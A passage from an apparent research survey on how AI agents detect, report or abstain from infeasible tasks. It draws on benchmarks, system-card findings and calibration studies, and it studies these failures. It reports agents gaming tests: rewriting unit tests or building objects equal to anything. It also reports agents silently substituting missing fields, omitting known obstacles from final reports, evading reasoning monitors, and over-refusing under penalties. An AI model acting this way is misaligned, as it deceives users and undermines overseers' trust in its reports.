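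The risk of false results makes a feasibility check worthwhile even when few requests are infeasible. In tokens alone, the check based on GPT-5.5's figures breaks even when 28% of requests are infeasible. Suppose half of the failed runs also mislead the user, with each case doing as much harm as wasting 50,000 tokens. The average loss from a failed run then rises from 6,000 to 31,000 tokens, and the check breaks even at about 5.5%.

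Three failures can produce a false result. The agent may not notice the obstacle. It may notice but continue anyway, for example by rewriting a test that its code cannot pass. Or it may notice but not tell the user. The last two often occur together, but an agent can also rewrite a test and tell the user it did so. An agent that overlooks obstacles needs a better check, whereas one that notices them may only need clearer instructions or a way to stop.

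### Form fields and columns that do not exist

The laptop order comes from *MIRAGE-Bench* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of situations in which agents tend to act on things that are not there. The researchers ran agents on simulated websites and office software and picked out the steps at which an obstacle was visible. At each of these steps, they saved the agent's instructions, its earlier actions and the current page. Each model under test receives this snapshot and chooses the next action, so all the models face the same situation.

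In one group of snapshots, the goal is unachievable because a field, column or product does not exist, or because the agent lacks permission. The agent can always report the problem instead of continuing. In the office tasks, the missing item usually has a name made of two random words. For example, an agent running on GPT-4o had to sort a list of incidents by "Company eye" and "Incident state". The page showed the available columns, which did not include "Company eye". The agent selected "Company" instead, without mentioning the difference. An ordinary program could have detected the problem by checking the requested name against the list of columns.

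In another example, the agent had to sort a catalogue by "Heavy shoulder". It clicked on an unrelated element and noted that it was assuming this was the right column header.

A second language model, o4-mini, reads the agent's reasoning and action and gives one of three scores. The lowest is for continuing as if the goal were achievable, the middle one for noticing a problem but only searching further or waiting, and the highest for reporting it. The paper gives the average score and the share of lowest scores. If the middle score is worth half a point, which fits the published figures, the other two shares follow:

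| Model | Continued as if achievable | Noticed but kept looking | Reported the problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 57% | 43% | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 59% | 33% | 8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 41% | 47% | 12% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 46% | 41% | 13% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 63% | 16% | 21% |
| DeepSeek-reasoner | 35% | 24% | 41% |

DeepSeek-reasoner's figures are less certain because some snapshots were too long for it. Among the other models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet reported the problem most often, but it also continued as if nothing were wrong more often than most. It was less likely than the others to notice a problem and keep looking.

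The middle column may include agents that would have reported the problem one step later. One agent had failed to find a field called "Life community" and decided to scroll down in case it appeared. Scrolling is reasonable on a long page, but the test ends after a single action, so we can't tell whether the agent would have given up, reported the problem or submitted the form without the field.

The scores are also approximate, since o4-mini agreed with human annotators 75.6% of the time on a sample of 160 cases from the whole benchmark. These snapshots include no feasible versions of the same tasks, so they do not measure false abstention. All the models are at least a year old, so the rates may not apply to current agents.

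### Travel requests that an agent cannot serve

*TravelBench* (Cheng, Hu and colleagues, 2025) uses real requests from the logs of a travel service, 1,000 of them solvable and 100 labeled unsolvable. The agent has ten tools for tasks such as finding places, planning routes and looking up trains or the weather. If it concludes that it lacks a tool or some necessary information, it should immediately reply with the tag "[Unsolved]". The score is the share of the 100 unsolvable requests for which the agent's first response contains this tag.

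Suppose a user asks for a reminder, but the agent has no tool for setting one. The agent scores zero if it misleads the user by replying "Your reminder is set", but it also scores zero if it explains that it cannot set reminders and omits the required tag. A low score therefore does not necessarily mean that an agent gives false answers.

The scores ranged from 35.0% for GPT-4.1 to 94.0% for Kimi-K2-0925, with GPT-5.1 at 80.0%. Being good at planning did not guarantee a high score. DeepSeek-V3.2 had the best results on the solvable requests but used the tag for only 51.3% of the unsolvable ones. Kimi-K2-0925 did much worse on the solvable requests, so it may just be quick to call a request unsolvable. The benchmark can't be used to check this because the instruction to use the tag appears only with the 100 unsolvable requests.

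Reasoning models did worse than comparable models that answer without extended reasoning. The gap was 28.3 percentage points for Qwen3-235B (51.7% against 80.0%), 11.0 points for Qwen3-30B and 14.3 points for Qwen3-4B. This resembles Yin and colleagues' finding that reasoning made models more likely to invent a tool when the right one was missing. But a reasoning model could also lose points here by offering a partial answer without the tag.

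Not all 100 requests are strictly infeasible. Three language models labelled the requests, and the researchers kept those that all three considered unsolvable. One accepted reason was missing context, which makes a request underspecified rather than infeasible. The labelling prompt gives the example "Go to that mall", with no earlier mention of a mall.

The three models that labelled the requests had each judged all 100 unsolvable, but they did not always use the tag when acting as agents. Qwen3-235B's reasoning version used it for only 51.7% of the requests, GPT-5.1 for 80.0% and Qwen-Plus for 83.7%. Some of the gap may be due to chance, because a model can label the same request differently on another attempt. The labelling prompt also took the models through a step-by-step feasibility analysis. Still, the gap suggests that an agent may miss an obstacle, or fail to report it, even when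 the same model can recognise it in a separate check.

### Programming tasks with contradictory tests

In programming, an agent can sometimes make an impossible task look finished by exploiting the test that checks its work. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) measures how often this happens. It starts from 103 self-contained programming problems from LiveCodeBench and 349 bugs in real software projects from SWE-bench. Each task comes with a written specification and unit tests, which are short programs that check whether the code behaves as expected.

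The researchers had a language model alter the tests in two ways. In the "one-off" version, it changed one expected result, so a function that should return 4 had to return 5. In the "conflicting" version, it kept the correct test and added the wrong one. These two tests form an unsatisfiable core because the same call has to return both 4 and 5. The researchers prompted the agent to follow the specification, to leave the tests unmodified, and to stop and explain if a test was wrong. They counted any pass as cheating.

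GPT-5 cheated on 76% of the one-off SWE-bench tasks and 54% of the conflicting ones, but on only 2.9% of the one-off LiveCodeBench tasks. Difficulty does not seem to be the reason, since models were more likely to cheat on SWE-bench tasks that were easy in their original form.

In one conflicting task, a test required a single error code to equal two different strings. GPT-5 put the code inside an object that counts as equal to any string and added a comment saying this was "to satisfy tests expecting flexible equality". The tests then passed, but any other part of the software that compared error codes could now get a wrong answer.

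In another task, the altered test required two references to the same Python class to be different objects. Claude Sonnet 3.7 wrote a comment explaining why this was wrong, then reversed the test, although the prompt had told it not to change the tests. On the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, OpenAI's models used various tricks, while the Claude models and Qwen3-Coder modified the tests in more than 79% of their successful attempts.

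Some passes may be legitimate. To check that a SWE-bench task was impossible, Zhong and colleagues confirmed that the altered tests rejected both the original fix and an empty one, but this doesn't rule out other solutions. In one of their examples, the tests check only that an error message contains the name "random_attr" and then that it contains "prop", so a message that mentions both would pass. Such a message could also meet the specification, which asks for an error about the missing attribute. No such solution exists when a test requires one number to equal both 4 and 5.

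### Prompts, test access and an option to stop

Small changes in the setup had large effects on the cheating rate. The figures below are for the conflicting tasks:

| Change | Tasks | Model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict prompt instead of a loose one | LiveCodeBench | GPT-5 | 92% | 1% |
| Strict prompt instead of a loose one | SWE-bench | GPT-5 | 66% | 54% |
| Strict prompt instead of a loose one | SWE-bench | Claude Opus 4.1 | 55% | 50% |
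| Option to stop | SWE-bench | GPT-5 | 54% | 9% |
| Option to stop | SWE-bench | o3 | 49% | 12% |
| One submission instead of several | SWE-bench | Average of all models | 38% | 33% |

The loosest prompt asked the agent to follow the specification and pass all the tests. It is impossible to do both here, so an agent that cheated was still following half of its instructions. A second prompt left out the demand to pass the tests, and GPT-5 and o3 still cheated on more than 85% of the LiveCodeBench tasks. The strictest prompt told agents to stop if a test contradicted the specification. This nearly eliminated cheating by GPT-5, but o3 still cheated on 33% of the tasks.

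The strict prompt worked less well on SWE-bench, where the agent has to navigate a large project. Agents in the main experiment also could not end a run early. If a submission failed, the agent received the test results and had to continue, even if it had already explained that the test was wrong.

The researchers then let agents submit the phrase "flag_for_human_intervention", which ended the run at once. This eliminated most of the cheating by GPT-5 and o3 but had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1. Performance on the original, solvable tasks fell only slightly, so the agents did not use the option to avoid ordinary work.

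Hiding the tests reduced cheating to nearly zero, but the agents also solved fewer of the original tasks. Making the tests read-only preserved the agents' performance and helped most with models such as Claude Opus 4.1, which mainly cheated by editing tests. Read-only tests did not stop agents from writing code that recognises a particular test and returns the expected result.

Models released in 2026 still exploit the tests in impossible programming tasks. *Section 4a* summarizes part of a system card, a report on a model's abilities and safety tests, from Claude's developer, Anthropic. It gives exploitation rates of 37.5% for Claude Mythos Preview and 45.0% for Claude Opus 4.6. A prompt that discouraged exploiting the tests lowered these rates to 20.0% and 37.5%, a much larger drop for Mythos Preview. The rates are not directly comparable with those in ImpossibleBench because the tasks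 may differ.

### Obstacles missing from the final report

An agent can do the feasible part of a task and still mislead the user about the rest. Suppose a user asks for total sales from three spreadsheets, but one file is missing. The total from the other two is useful if the agent says what it left out. Otherwise, the user will think it covers all three.

OpenAI found that two models from November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, were "more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting their work" than their predecessor, GPT-6 Astra. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes this from the summary of the "Blocker Deception" section of OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a commentary on the card.

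The word "known" matters because a model that overlooked an obstacle would have had nothing to report. On most alignment tests, both models performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra, so a model can become worse at telling the user about obstacles without becoming generally worse at following its developer's intentions.

When an agent detects an obstacle but leaves it out of its final message, a separate program could catch the omission by comparing the message with the agent's log. If the log contains a "file not found" error that the agent never resolved, and the message does not mention the file, the program could add a warning or send the message back for correction. Better detection would not solve this problem, since the agent has already detected the obstacle.

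### Telling the three failures apart

Distinguishing the three failures requires knowing whether the agent noticed the obstacle, what it did next and what it told the user. None of the three benchmarks records all of this.

MIRAGE-Bench is best at showing whether an agent noticed the problem, because the judge reads the agent's reasoning. In the laptop order, for example, Zhang and colleagues found no sign that the agent had recognised the missing option and decided to skip it. But an agent may notice a problem without writing it down, and the snapshot ends before the agent gives a final report.

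Monitoring a model's reasoning may also become less reliable. GPT-6.2 Astra was better than GPT-6 Astra at evading monitors of its reasoning in some tests, according to the system card's summary as quoted by Mowshowitz.

ImpossibleBench gives stronger evidence that agents notice that a task is impossible and continue anyway. No ordinary function can return both 4 and 5 for the same input, so an agent that passes a test requiring both must have got around the contradiction in some unusual way. The evidence from the one-off tasks is less clear, since an agent could pass them by misreading the specification. The benchmark also counts only passes, so an agent that tried to cheat and failed gets the same score as one that stopped and explained the problem.

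The benchmark does not score what the agent told the user either. Claude Sonnet 3.7 disclosed its change in a code comment, which a programmer might miss. In one task, Claude Opus 4.1 had to make a database program stop using outdated option names, but the altered test expected an outdated name to take priority. The agent wrote code that passed the test and described this as backward compatibility. Even with the full record, Zhong and colleagues could not tell whether it had misunderstood the task or made up an excuse.

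Two Claude models also read the records to look for cheating. They caught 86% to 89% of it on LiveCodeBench but only 42% to 65% on SWE-bench. A user who sees only the final code and a short summary would probably miss even more.

TravelBench scores only the tag, so it cannot distinguish between the failures within a single run. OpenAI's tests for omitted obstacles directly target the third failure, but an agent that reports every obstacle it notices may still overlook many.

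Researchers could measure all three with a single set of impossible tasks. They would first ask the model in a separate conversation whether each task is feasible, then run the agent, record whether it stopped, and compare its final message with its log. An agent that names the obstacle in its log has noticed it. If it recognises the obstacle only in the separate conversation, it has the ability but did not use it during the run. Researchers should also include feasible versions of the tasks to measure how often the model reports obstacles that do not exist.

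### Does training that rewards completion explain these failures?

Developers often train agents with reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for good results. If the reward is 1 when the tests pass and 0 otherwise, stopping never earns a reward, even when the task is impossible, but exploiting the tests sometimes does. This training could therefore teach a model to continue after it notices an obstacle.

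The same reward could encourage omissions. If a grader sees only the final report and does not know that a file was missing, a confident summary may score higher than one that mentions the missing file. It is less clear why this reward would stop a model from noticing a missing column, but a model trained only on feasible tasks gets no practice in looking for obstacles.

The best supporting evidence is an experiment by Yin and colleagues, in which rewarding a model for correct tool calls made it far more likely to make up missing tools. Because they compared the same model before and after training, the change must come from the training. But the experiment used one small model, and making up a tool does not show whether the model knew the real one was missing.

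The three benchmarks test finished models, so they cannot isolate the effect of training. Zhang and colleagues suspect that fine-tuning models to be helpful in conversation may encourage them to fill gaps with plausible guesses. All the models they tested had been fine-tuned this way, so they had no model without it for comparison.

Zhong and colleagues found that agents generally cheated more when they had a fuller set of tools, and suggest that this is because developers mostly train models in such setups. Another, simpler explanation for the LiveCodeBench results is that the agent in the basic setup has no tools and cannot edit the test file, so it has fewer ways to cheat.

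The strict prompt reduced GPT-5's cheating on conflicting LiveCodeBench tasks from almost every task to almost none, without further training. The model could evidently recognise the contradiction and stop, but did not do so by default. A reward for passing tests could explain this, and so could a general tendency to assume that the user's tests are right.

More capable models do not always cheat more. In ImpossibleBench they generally did, but Claude Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4 cheated less than the older and weaker Claude Sonnet 3.7. The training of the two newer models may have discouraged cheating.

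Researchers could test the effect of rewards directly by training two copies of the same model on the same mixture of feasible and impossible tasks. One copy would earn a reward only for completing tasks, while the other would also earn one for correctly reporting that a task is impossible. If the second copy still overlooked missing columns but stopped rewriting tests, the reward would explain why agents continue with impossible tasks but not why they fail to notice that the tasks are impossible.

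## Deciding whether to start, continue or quit: abstention and calibration

An agent that has neither a plan nor a proof of infeasibility has to decide whether the request is worth attempting at all. The answer depends on its chance of success within its search budget b, which is the product of two probabilities:

P(success within b) = P(feasible) × P(finding a plan within b, if feasible).

The probability that a request is feasible does not depend on the search budget, but a larger budget usually raises the chance of finding a plan if one exists. If a request is proven infeasible, the chance of success is zero at any budget, so the agent should stop even if it has budget left. A feasible but hard request may have a low chance of success with the current budget and a much higher one with a larger budget.

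### When a try is worth its cost

Suppose a request is feasible with probability 0.9, and each try has a 0.3 chance of finding a plan if one exists. A valid plan earns 10 points, and each try deducts 3. One try earns 0.9 × 0.3 × 10 = 2.7 points on average, which is less than the 3 deducted, so it isn't worth making. If the deduction were 2, a try would gain 0.7 points on average.

Another request could have the same 27% chance of success for the opposite reason, with a 0.3 probability of being feasible and a 0.9 chance of success if it is. At a cost of 2, one try is worthwhile here too. The 27% estimate is enough to decide whether to start, but not when to quit, because that depends on how much a failure lowers the probability of feasibility. By Bayes' rule, it falls from 0.9 to 0.86 for the hard request, but from 0.3 to 0.04 for this doubtful one. A second try then has an expected value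 of 2.6 for the hard request and 0.4 for the doubtful one. If the tries are independent, the agent should give up on the hard request after five failures and on the doubtful one after a single failure.

For the hard request, trying up to five times has an expected gain of about 1.5. A perfect feasibility check before the first attempt would raise this to 3.0, because the agent would skip the request if it was infeasible and otherwise keep trying until it succeeded. The check is therefore worth up to 1.5 in this example.

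A failed try may also do harm, for instance if the agent books the wrong flight. Let p be the chance of success, V the value of a plan, L the loss from a failure and c the cost of a try. One try is worthwhile only if pV − (1 − p)L > c, which gives

p > (c + L) / (V + L).

With V = 10 and c = 2, the threshold is 20% if failures are harmless. A loss of 1 per failure raises it to 27.3%, slightly more than the chance of success in the example.

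### Calibration and discrimination

Using such a threshold requires good estimates, and estimates can be good in two ways. Suppose an agent can complete 50 of 100 tasks. If it gives every task a 50% chance, it is perfectly calibrated, but its estimates are useless for choosing between tasks. If it gives a 90% chance to the tasks it can complete and 80% to the others, it is badly overconfident, but it has perfect discrimination, meaning that its estimates completely separate the two groups.

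A common measure of discrimination is the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that the agent's estimate is higher for a randomly chosen task it completes than for a randomly chosen task it fails, with ties counting as half. The first agent above has an AUROC of 0.5, the same as random guessing, and the second has 1.

Overconfidence is the easier fault to repair. A developer with records of past tasks can raise the second agent's threshold to 85%, and it will then choose correctly every time, but no threshold helps the first agent. Even a high AUROC does not show that an agent can identify infeasible tasks, because the agent may give the same low estimate to an infeasible task and a feasible one that is too hard for it.

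### Predicting success before starting

In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) measured both properties. They showed language models 1,140 Python tasks from BigCodeBench and asked for the probability of solving each one in a single attempt, warning that a failed attempt would be a costly mistake. The models then attempted the tasks in separate runs.

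Every model overestimated its success rate, but most were better than chance at predicting which tasks they would solve (AUROC above 0.5). More capable Claude models were less overconfident and tended to have better discrimination, but the GPT and Llama models showed no such trend. BigCodeBench tasks all come with working solutions, so they are all feasible, and the experiment measures only how well a model predicts whether it will find one. The researchers had to turn off the reasoning mode because a model could otherwise have solved the task in its hidden reasoning before giving an estimate.

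In a second experiment, the models had to act on their estimates. Each model received nine single-task programming contracts in a row and could accept or decline each one. A correct solution earned $1 and a wrong one cost $1. The model saw the result of every contract it accepted, and its prompt included an instruction to treat failures as a sign of overconfidence. Half of the tasks came from a set that all the models had solved, and the other half from a set that none had.

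If a model accepts a share h of the tasks it can solve and a share m of those it can't, its expected profit per contract is (h − m)/2 dollars. Accepting every contract or a random half of them earns nothing on average. A perfect predictor would earn 50 cents per contract.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet at first accepted too many contracts, but by the fifth it accepted about half, which is the ideal rate, and its profits rose. Its discrimination, measured by AUROC, did not improve. Its estimates already contained some information about which tasks it could solve, and it used them better by becoming more selective. GPT-4.1's discrimination improved slightly, but it kept accepting too many contracts and earned roughly nothing.

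After nine contracts, all the models still put their average chance of success above 50%, although half of the tasks were beyond them. Barkan and colleagues found that the models' decisions were nevertheless close to rational given these inflated estimates. The models also needed better than even odds to accept a contract, and this risk aversion partly offset their overconfidence.

The contracts were probably easier to tell apart than ordinary tasks, because the selection left out every task that some models solved and others failed. The results are also about a year old, and the newest models tested were GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

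A model's internal activations, as well as its stated estimate, can provide information about its chances of success. The classifiers in *Doomed from the Start* use these activations after the first round of interaction to predict whether an agent will fail. *No Answer Needed* (Cencerrado and colleagues, 2025), which Barkan and colleagues cite, uses the same kind of classifier, a linear probe, even earlier, to predict from the question alone whether a model's answer will be accurate.

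A probe trained only on success and failure labels predicts the probability that the task is feasible multiplied by the probability that the model solves it if it is. A low prediction doesn't show which of the two is low. To recognise infeasibility, the probe needs training tasks labelled as infeasible, which a solver could supply for formal problems.

*Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports that reasoning models internally recognize whether a problem is solvable but fail to abstain when it isn't. If this also holds for planning, a probe could catch some infeasible requests that the agent would otherwise attempt.

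### Deciding whether to continue

An agent sees more of the task as it works, so its estimates of its chance of success should improve. Barkan and colleagues tested this on 499 programming tasks from SWE-bench Verified. The models could make up to 70 tool calls per task and gave an estimate after each call.

The Claude Sonnet models instead became more overconfident as they worked. Their discrimination improved during the early steps, then fell below its starting level. Their confidence rose quickly on tasks they went on to solve, but it also rose slowly on the others, so the two groups became harder to tell apart. For these models, how fast confidence rises early in a run may be a better signal for stopping than how high it is later.

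Most of the OpenAI models became better at discriminating, but only GPT-4o, the weakest model in the test, became much less overconfident. The reasoning models did no better than the others. Lin and colleagues found a similar problem in *BAGEN*, where models often still predicted success late in failed runs.

An agent can also decide to quit without stating a probability. *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself* (Bonagiri, Kumaraguru and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 models on 144 tasks in simulated settings such as banking, health records and home security. The requests were harmless but left out important details. In one, a user wants to give Alice Smith delivery access to the house, but it is unclear which person the user means.

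The researchers compared a standard prompt with one that mentioned the option to quit and one that listed situations in which the agent must quit, such as not being able to rule out harm. Another language model, Qwen3-32B, rated safety and helpfulness from 0 to 3. The table compares the standard prompt with the one that listed the situations:

| Model | Tasks it quit | Safety | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
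| Claude 4 Sonnet | 72.2% | 1.01 → 2.22 | 1.05 → 1.03 |
| GPT-4o | 57.6% | 0.89 → 1.87 | 1.16 → 0.85 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 18.8% | 0.85 → 1.14 | 1.06 → 1.12 |
| GPT-5 | 11.8% | 1.78 → 2.11 | 1.96 → 1.91 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.0% | 0.45 → 0.41 | 0.78 → 0.81 |

Across all 12 models, the rules raised safety by an average of 0.40 points and lowered helpfulness by 0.03. Merely mentioning the option raised safety by 0.17. Bonagiri and colleagues infer that agents have a bias towards completing tasks, which only explicit instructions overcome.

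They also suggest that the agents mostly quit tasks they would have handled badly anyway, which would explain why helpfulness hardly fell. But the test scenarios were designed to make agents fail, and the study had no comparison group of clear, safe requests. The same instructions could reduce helpfulness more on everyday work, and GPT-4o already lost 27% of its helpfulness score in these tests.

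The agents quit because of risk or missing information, not because a request was infeasible. In terms of the threshold above, the rules were instructions to give more weight to the loss L, and they did not help the agents estimate whether a plan existed.

An agent that continues must also decide how to use its remaining budget. *Inference-Time Budget Control for LLM Search Agents* (Fang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes a controller for agents that answer questions by searching documents. At each step, the controller chooses between searching, splitting the question into parts and answering. It scores each action by estimating the expected progress, subtracting a penalty that depends on the remaining budget, and dividing the result by the action's cost. It then adjusts the scores with fixed rules, for example to prevent premature answers, and takes the action with the highest score.

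With Qwen3-32B and a limit of two tool calls and 300 output tokens, the controller took an average of 15.2 seconds per question, compared with 20.9 seconds for BAVT, the tree-search method it builds on. In tests that removed one component at a time, answer quality fell most without the budget penalty.

A larger budget did not always help. On one set of questions, the average overlap with the correct answer fell from 60.5% to 55.8% when the limit rose to three tool calls and 500 tokens. Fang and colleagues attribute such declines to redundant searches and errors in producing the final answer. A planning agent that can check its plans reliably can avoid this loss by keeping the first valid one.

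The controller cannot decline a question. Its "abstention" only means choosing not to rewrite a finished answer. When every action looks unpromising, it still has to pick one, so given an unanswerable question it would either produce an answer or exhaust its budget. Adding an option to decline would require an estimate of whether the question has an answer.

### Declining to answer questions

Single-question tests measure abstention on a much larger scale than agent tests, and they cover two reasons for failure. Some questions have no definite answer given the available information, which corresponds to infeasibility. Others have a well-established answer that the model doesn't know, which is closer to a feasible request that is too hard.

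*AbstentionBench* mainly tests whether models abstain on questions without a definite answer. Its 20 datasets contain more than 35,000 such questions. In one example, a user asks how much of a drug to give a dog and states the dose per kilogram but not the dog's weight. The main score is the share of these questions on which the model abstains.

Scores for 20 models released in 2024 and early 2025 ranged, depending on the dataset, from near-perfect on questions that nobody can answer to almost zero on a set of medical questions with missing details. Llama models with 8 billion and 405 billion parameters abstained about equally often. Two models trained for reasoning abstained 24% less on average than the models they were based on, even in mathematics and science, their main areas of training. They often made up the missing information. Some also expressed doubt in their reasoning but then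 gave a definite answer.

The benchmark's results for Tülu 3 after each stage of training also provide evidence on whether rewarding completion makes models less willing to stop. Abstention generally improved during the first two stages, which used example answers and human preferences, although it got worse for questions with missing context. Abstention then declined after reinforcement learning that rewarded verifiably correct answers.

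Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* tests the other case, in which an answer exists but the model may not know it. This benchmark, from a company that compares AI models, consists of factual questions in areas such as law, health and software. Its "hallucination rate" is the share of wrong answers among all responses that were not correct:

wrong / (wrong + partly correct + declined).

In November 2026 this rate was 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). It was 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. GPT-6.2 Astra knew more answers than any other model except Claude Fable 5.2, so extensive knowledge does not prevent a model from guessing.

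The 59% is a share of only the questions that Astra did not answer correctly, so it does not mean that most of Astra's answers are wrong. A model that answers 65% of the questions correctly and gives wrong answers to 59% of the rest is wrong on about 21% of all the questions.

A low rate also doesn't prove that a model can tell which questions it can answer correctly, since a model that declined every question would score 0%. In September 2026, a very small model, MiniCPM5-1B, had the lowest rate on an earlier version of the benchmark, at 1%, according to Artificial Analysis. To judge this ability, one would also need to know how many of the declined questions the model could have answered correctly.

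The benchmark's net score, which is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, gives some of this information. Gemini 4 Carbon had the highest score, 54, which with its hallucination rate of 11% implies that it answered about 59% of the questions correctly and 5% wrongly. Claude Fable 5.1 got more questions right (68%) but scored only 46, so it must have answered 22% wrongly. Claude would rank above Gemini if the penalty for a wrong answer were less than about half a point instead of a full point.

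Artificial Analysis (2025) reported that the best models scored only slightly above zero when the benchmark was new, in November 2025. The company has since made the benchmark harder by removing questions that had become too easy. A score of 54 is therefore a large improvement in less than a year.

### One general trait or several skills?

If an agent's tendency to abstain on factual questions predicted how it handles infeasible requests, developers could use a short quiz to choose a planning agent. Such a link would be plausible if a model applied the same general estimate of its limits to every task.

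There is some evidence that language models have a sense of how much they know. In *Do Large Language Models Know How Much They Know?*, Prato, Huang and colleagues (2025) asked models to list everything they knew about specific topics and checked whether they recalled too much, too little or the right amount. All the models tested showed this awareness once they were large enough.

Reasoning training and explicit instructions affect abstention in opposite directions across many settings. Reasoning training reduced abstention on AbstentionBench, and Yin and colleagues found that such training made a model far more likely to invent missing tools. Explicit instructions increased abstention on AbstentionBench, made agents quit risky tasks more often in the study by Bonagiri and colleagues, and reduced GPT-5's cheating on impossible programming tasks.

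But these influences may change only how readily a model declines, not how well it recognises when it should. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's contracts show that the two can change separately. A shared readiness to decline would make abstention rates rise and fall together across tasks, even if recognising a missing tool and recognising a gap in one's knowledge were unrelated skills.

Several comparisons suggest that recognizing an infeasible request and recognizing a gap in one's own knowledge are at least partly separate skills. GPT-5.6 declined nearly all the infeasible requests in the TREK travel benchmark, yet GPT-5.6 Sol had a hallucination rate of 92% on factual questions, according to Artificial Analysis (2026). This may be because an agent can see when a search returns nothing but has no similar sign of a gap in the model's memory.

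The next model, GPT-6 Astra, lowered the hallucination rate to 51%. The change was much larger on a different test, which measured how often models went beyond their authorised target when they faced a difficult or impossible task. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, without the safeguards used in OpenAI's products, did so in 48% of cases, and GPT-6 Astra in none. A model can therefore stay within its limits on an impossible task and still guess at about half of the facts it doesn't know.

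Similarly, AbstentionBench found no model that was consistently the best across its datasets. Models that gave more correct answers also abstained better on mathematics problems with missing information, but worse on questions about events after their training. Model size made little difference in AbstentionBench, although it mattered for models' awareness of their own knowledge, which Prato and colleagues measured.

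The evidence favours separate skills and a partly shared readiness to decline. But it comes from different models, prompts and scoring methods, which could explain some of the contrasts. A better test would give the same models factual questions, programming contracts and infeasible planning requests, and measure the AUROC on each. Because the AUROC does not depend on where a model sets its threshold, it would measure recognition separately from readiness to decline. If there is one general trait, the models that discriminate best on one type of task should also do so on the others, even after accounting for differences in general ability.

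Until someone runs such a test, a low hallucination rate is weak evidence that an agent will recognise a budget that is too small.

### How scoring rewards guessing or refusal

A model's readiness to decline depends partly on how developers score it. Many benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with probability p of being right scores p points on average, so guessing is better than abstaining whenever p is above zero.

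*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) draws the same conclusion and lists eight widely cited benchmarks, including SWE-bench, that use this kind of scoring. Developers who use such scores to choose between versions of a model, or as rewards in training, favour the versions that guess.

Penalties for errors change this. If a wrong answer costs k points, guessing earns p − (1 − p)k on average, so it beats abstaining only if

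p > k / (1 + k).

A penalty of one point gives a threshold of 50%, as in the programming contracts and the net score of AA-Omniscience. Three points raise it to 75%, and nine points to 90%.

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) proposes stating a confidence target in the instructions, including in the established benchmarks used to compare most models. Under the formula above, a target of t corresponds to a penalty of t / (1 − t). The right penalty depends on the use, since a wrong drug dose does more harm than a wrong restaurant recommendation.

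Penalties can also cause over-refusal, where a model declines tasks it should attempt. This happens most easily when the model discriminates poorly between questions it will get right and questions it will get wrong. Suppose it would answer 60 of 100 questions correctly but gives each the same 60% chance. If a correct answer earns one point and a wrong answer loses one, answering everything scores 60 − 40 = 20 points. If a wrong answer loses two points, answering everything scores 60 − 80 = −20, so the model does best by declining all 100, including the 60 it would have answered correctly. A model that discriminates perfectly would answer exactly those 60 under either penalty.

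Even a model with accurate estimates will refuse too often if the penalty for a wrong answer exceeds the real harm of an error. If users would want any answer that is more likely right than wrong, a penalty of nine points makes the model withhold every answer that has between a 50% and 90% chance of being right.

In the experiment with programming contracts, the $1 penalty did not make Claude 3.5 Sonnet refuse too often, since its acceptance rate settled near the ideal. But the penalty appeared only in the prompt, and training a model with penalties could have different effects.

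Scoring for planning agents should also distinguish between declaring a request infeasible and reporting that a search failed. Suppose an agent gets one point for a valid plan or for correctly declaring a request infeasible, zero for reporting a failed search, and minus three for wrongly declaring a request infeasible. If q is the probability that no plan exists, declaring the request infeasible earns q − 3(1 − q) points on average, which is better than reporting a failed search only if q is above 75%.

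For a hard request that is feasible with probability 0.9, q is 0.1. After an unsuccessful search, the agent would lose 2.6 points on average by calling the request infeasible, so it should report that it found no plan. Five failures with a success rate of 0.3 per try would raise q to only 0.4. An agent with a valid proof of infeasibility, based on complete data, can call the request infeasible and expect the full point.
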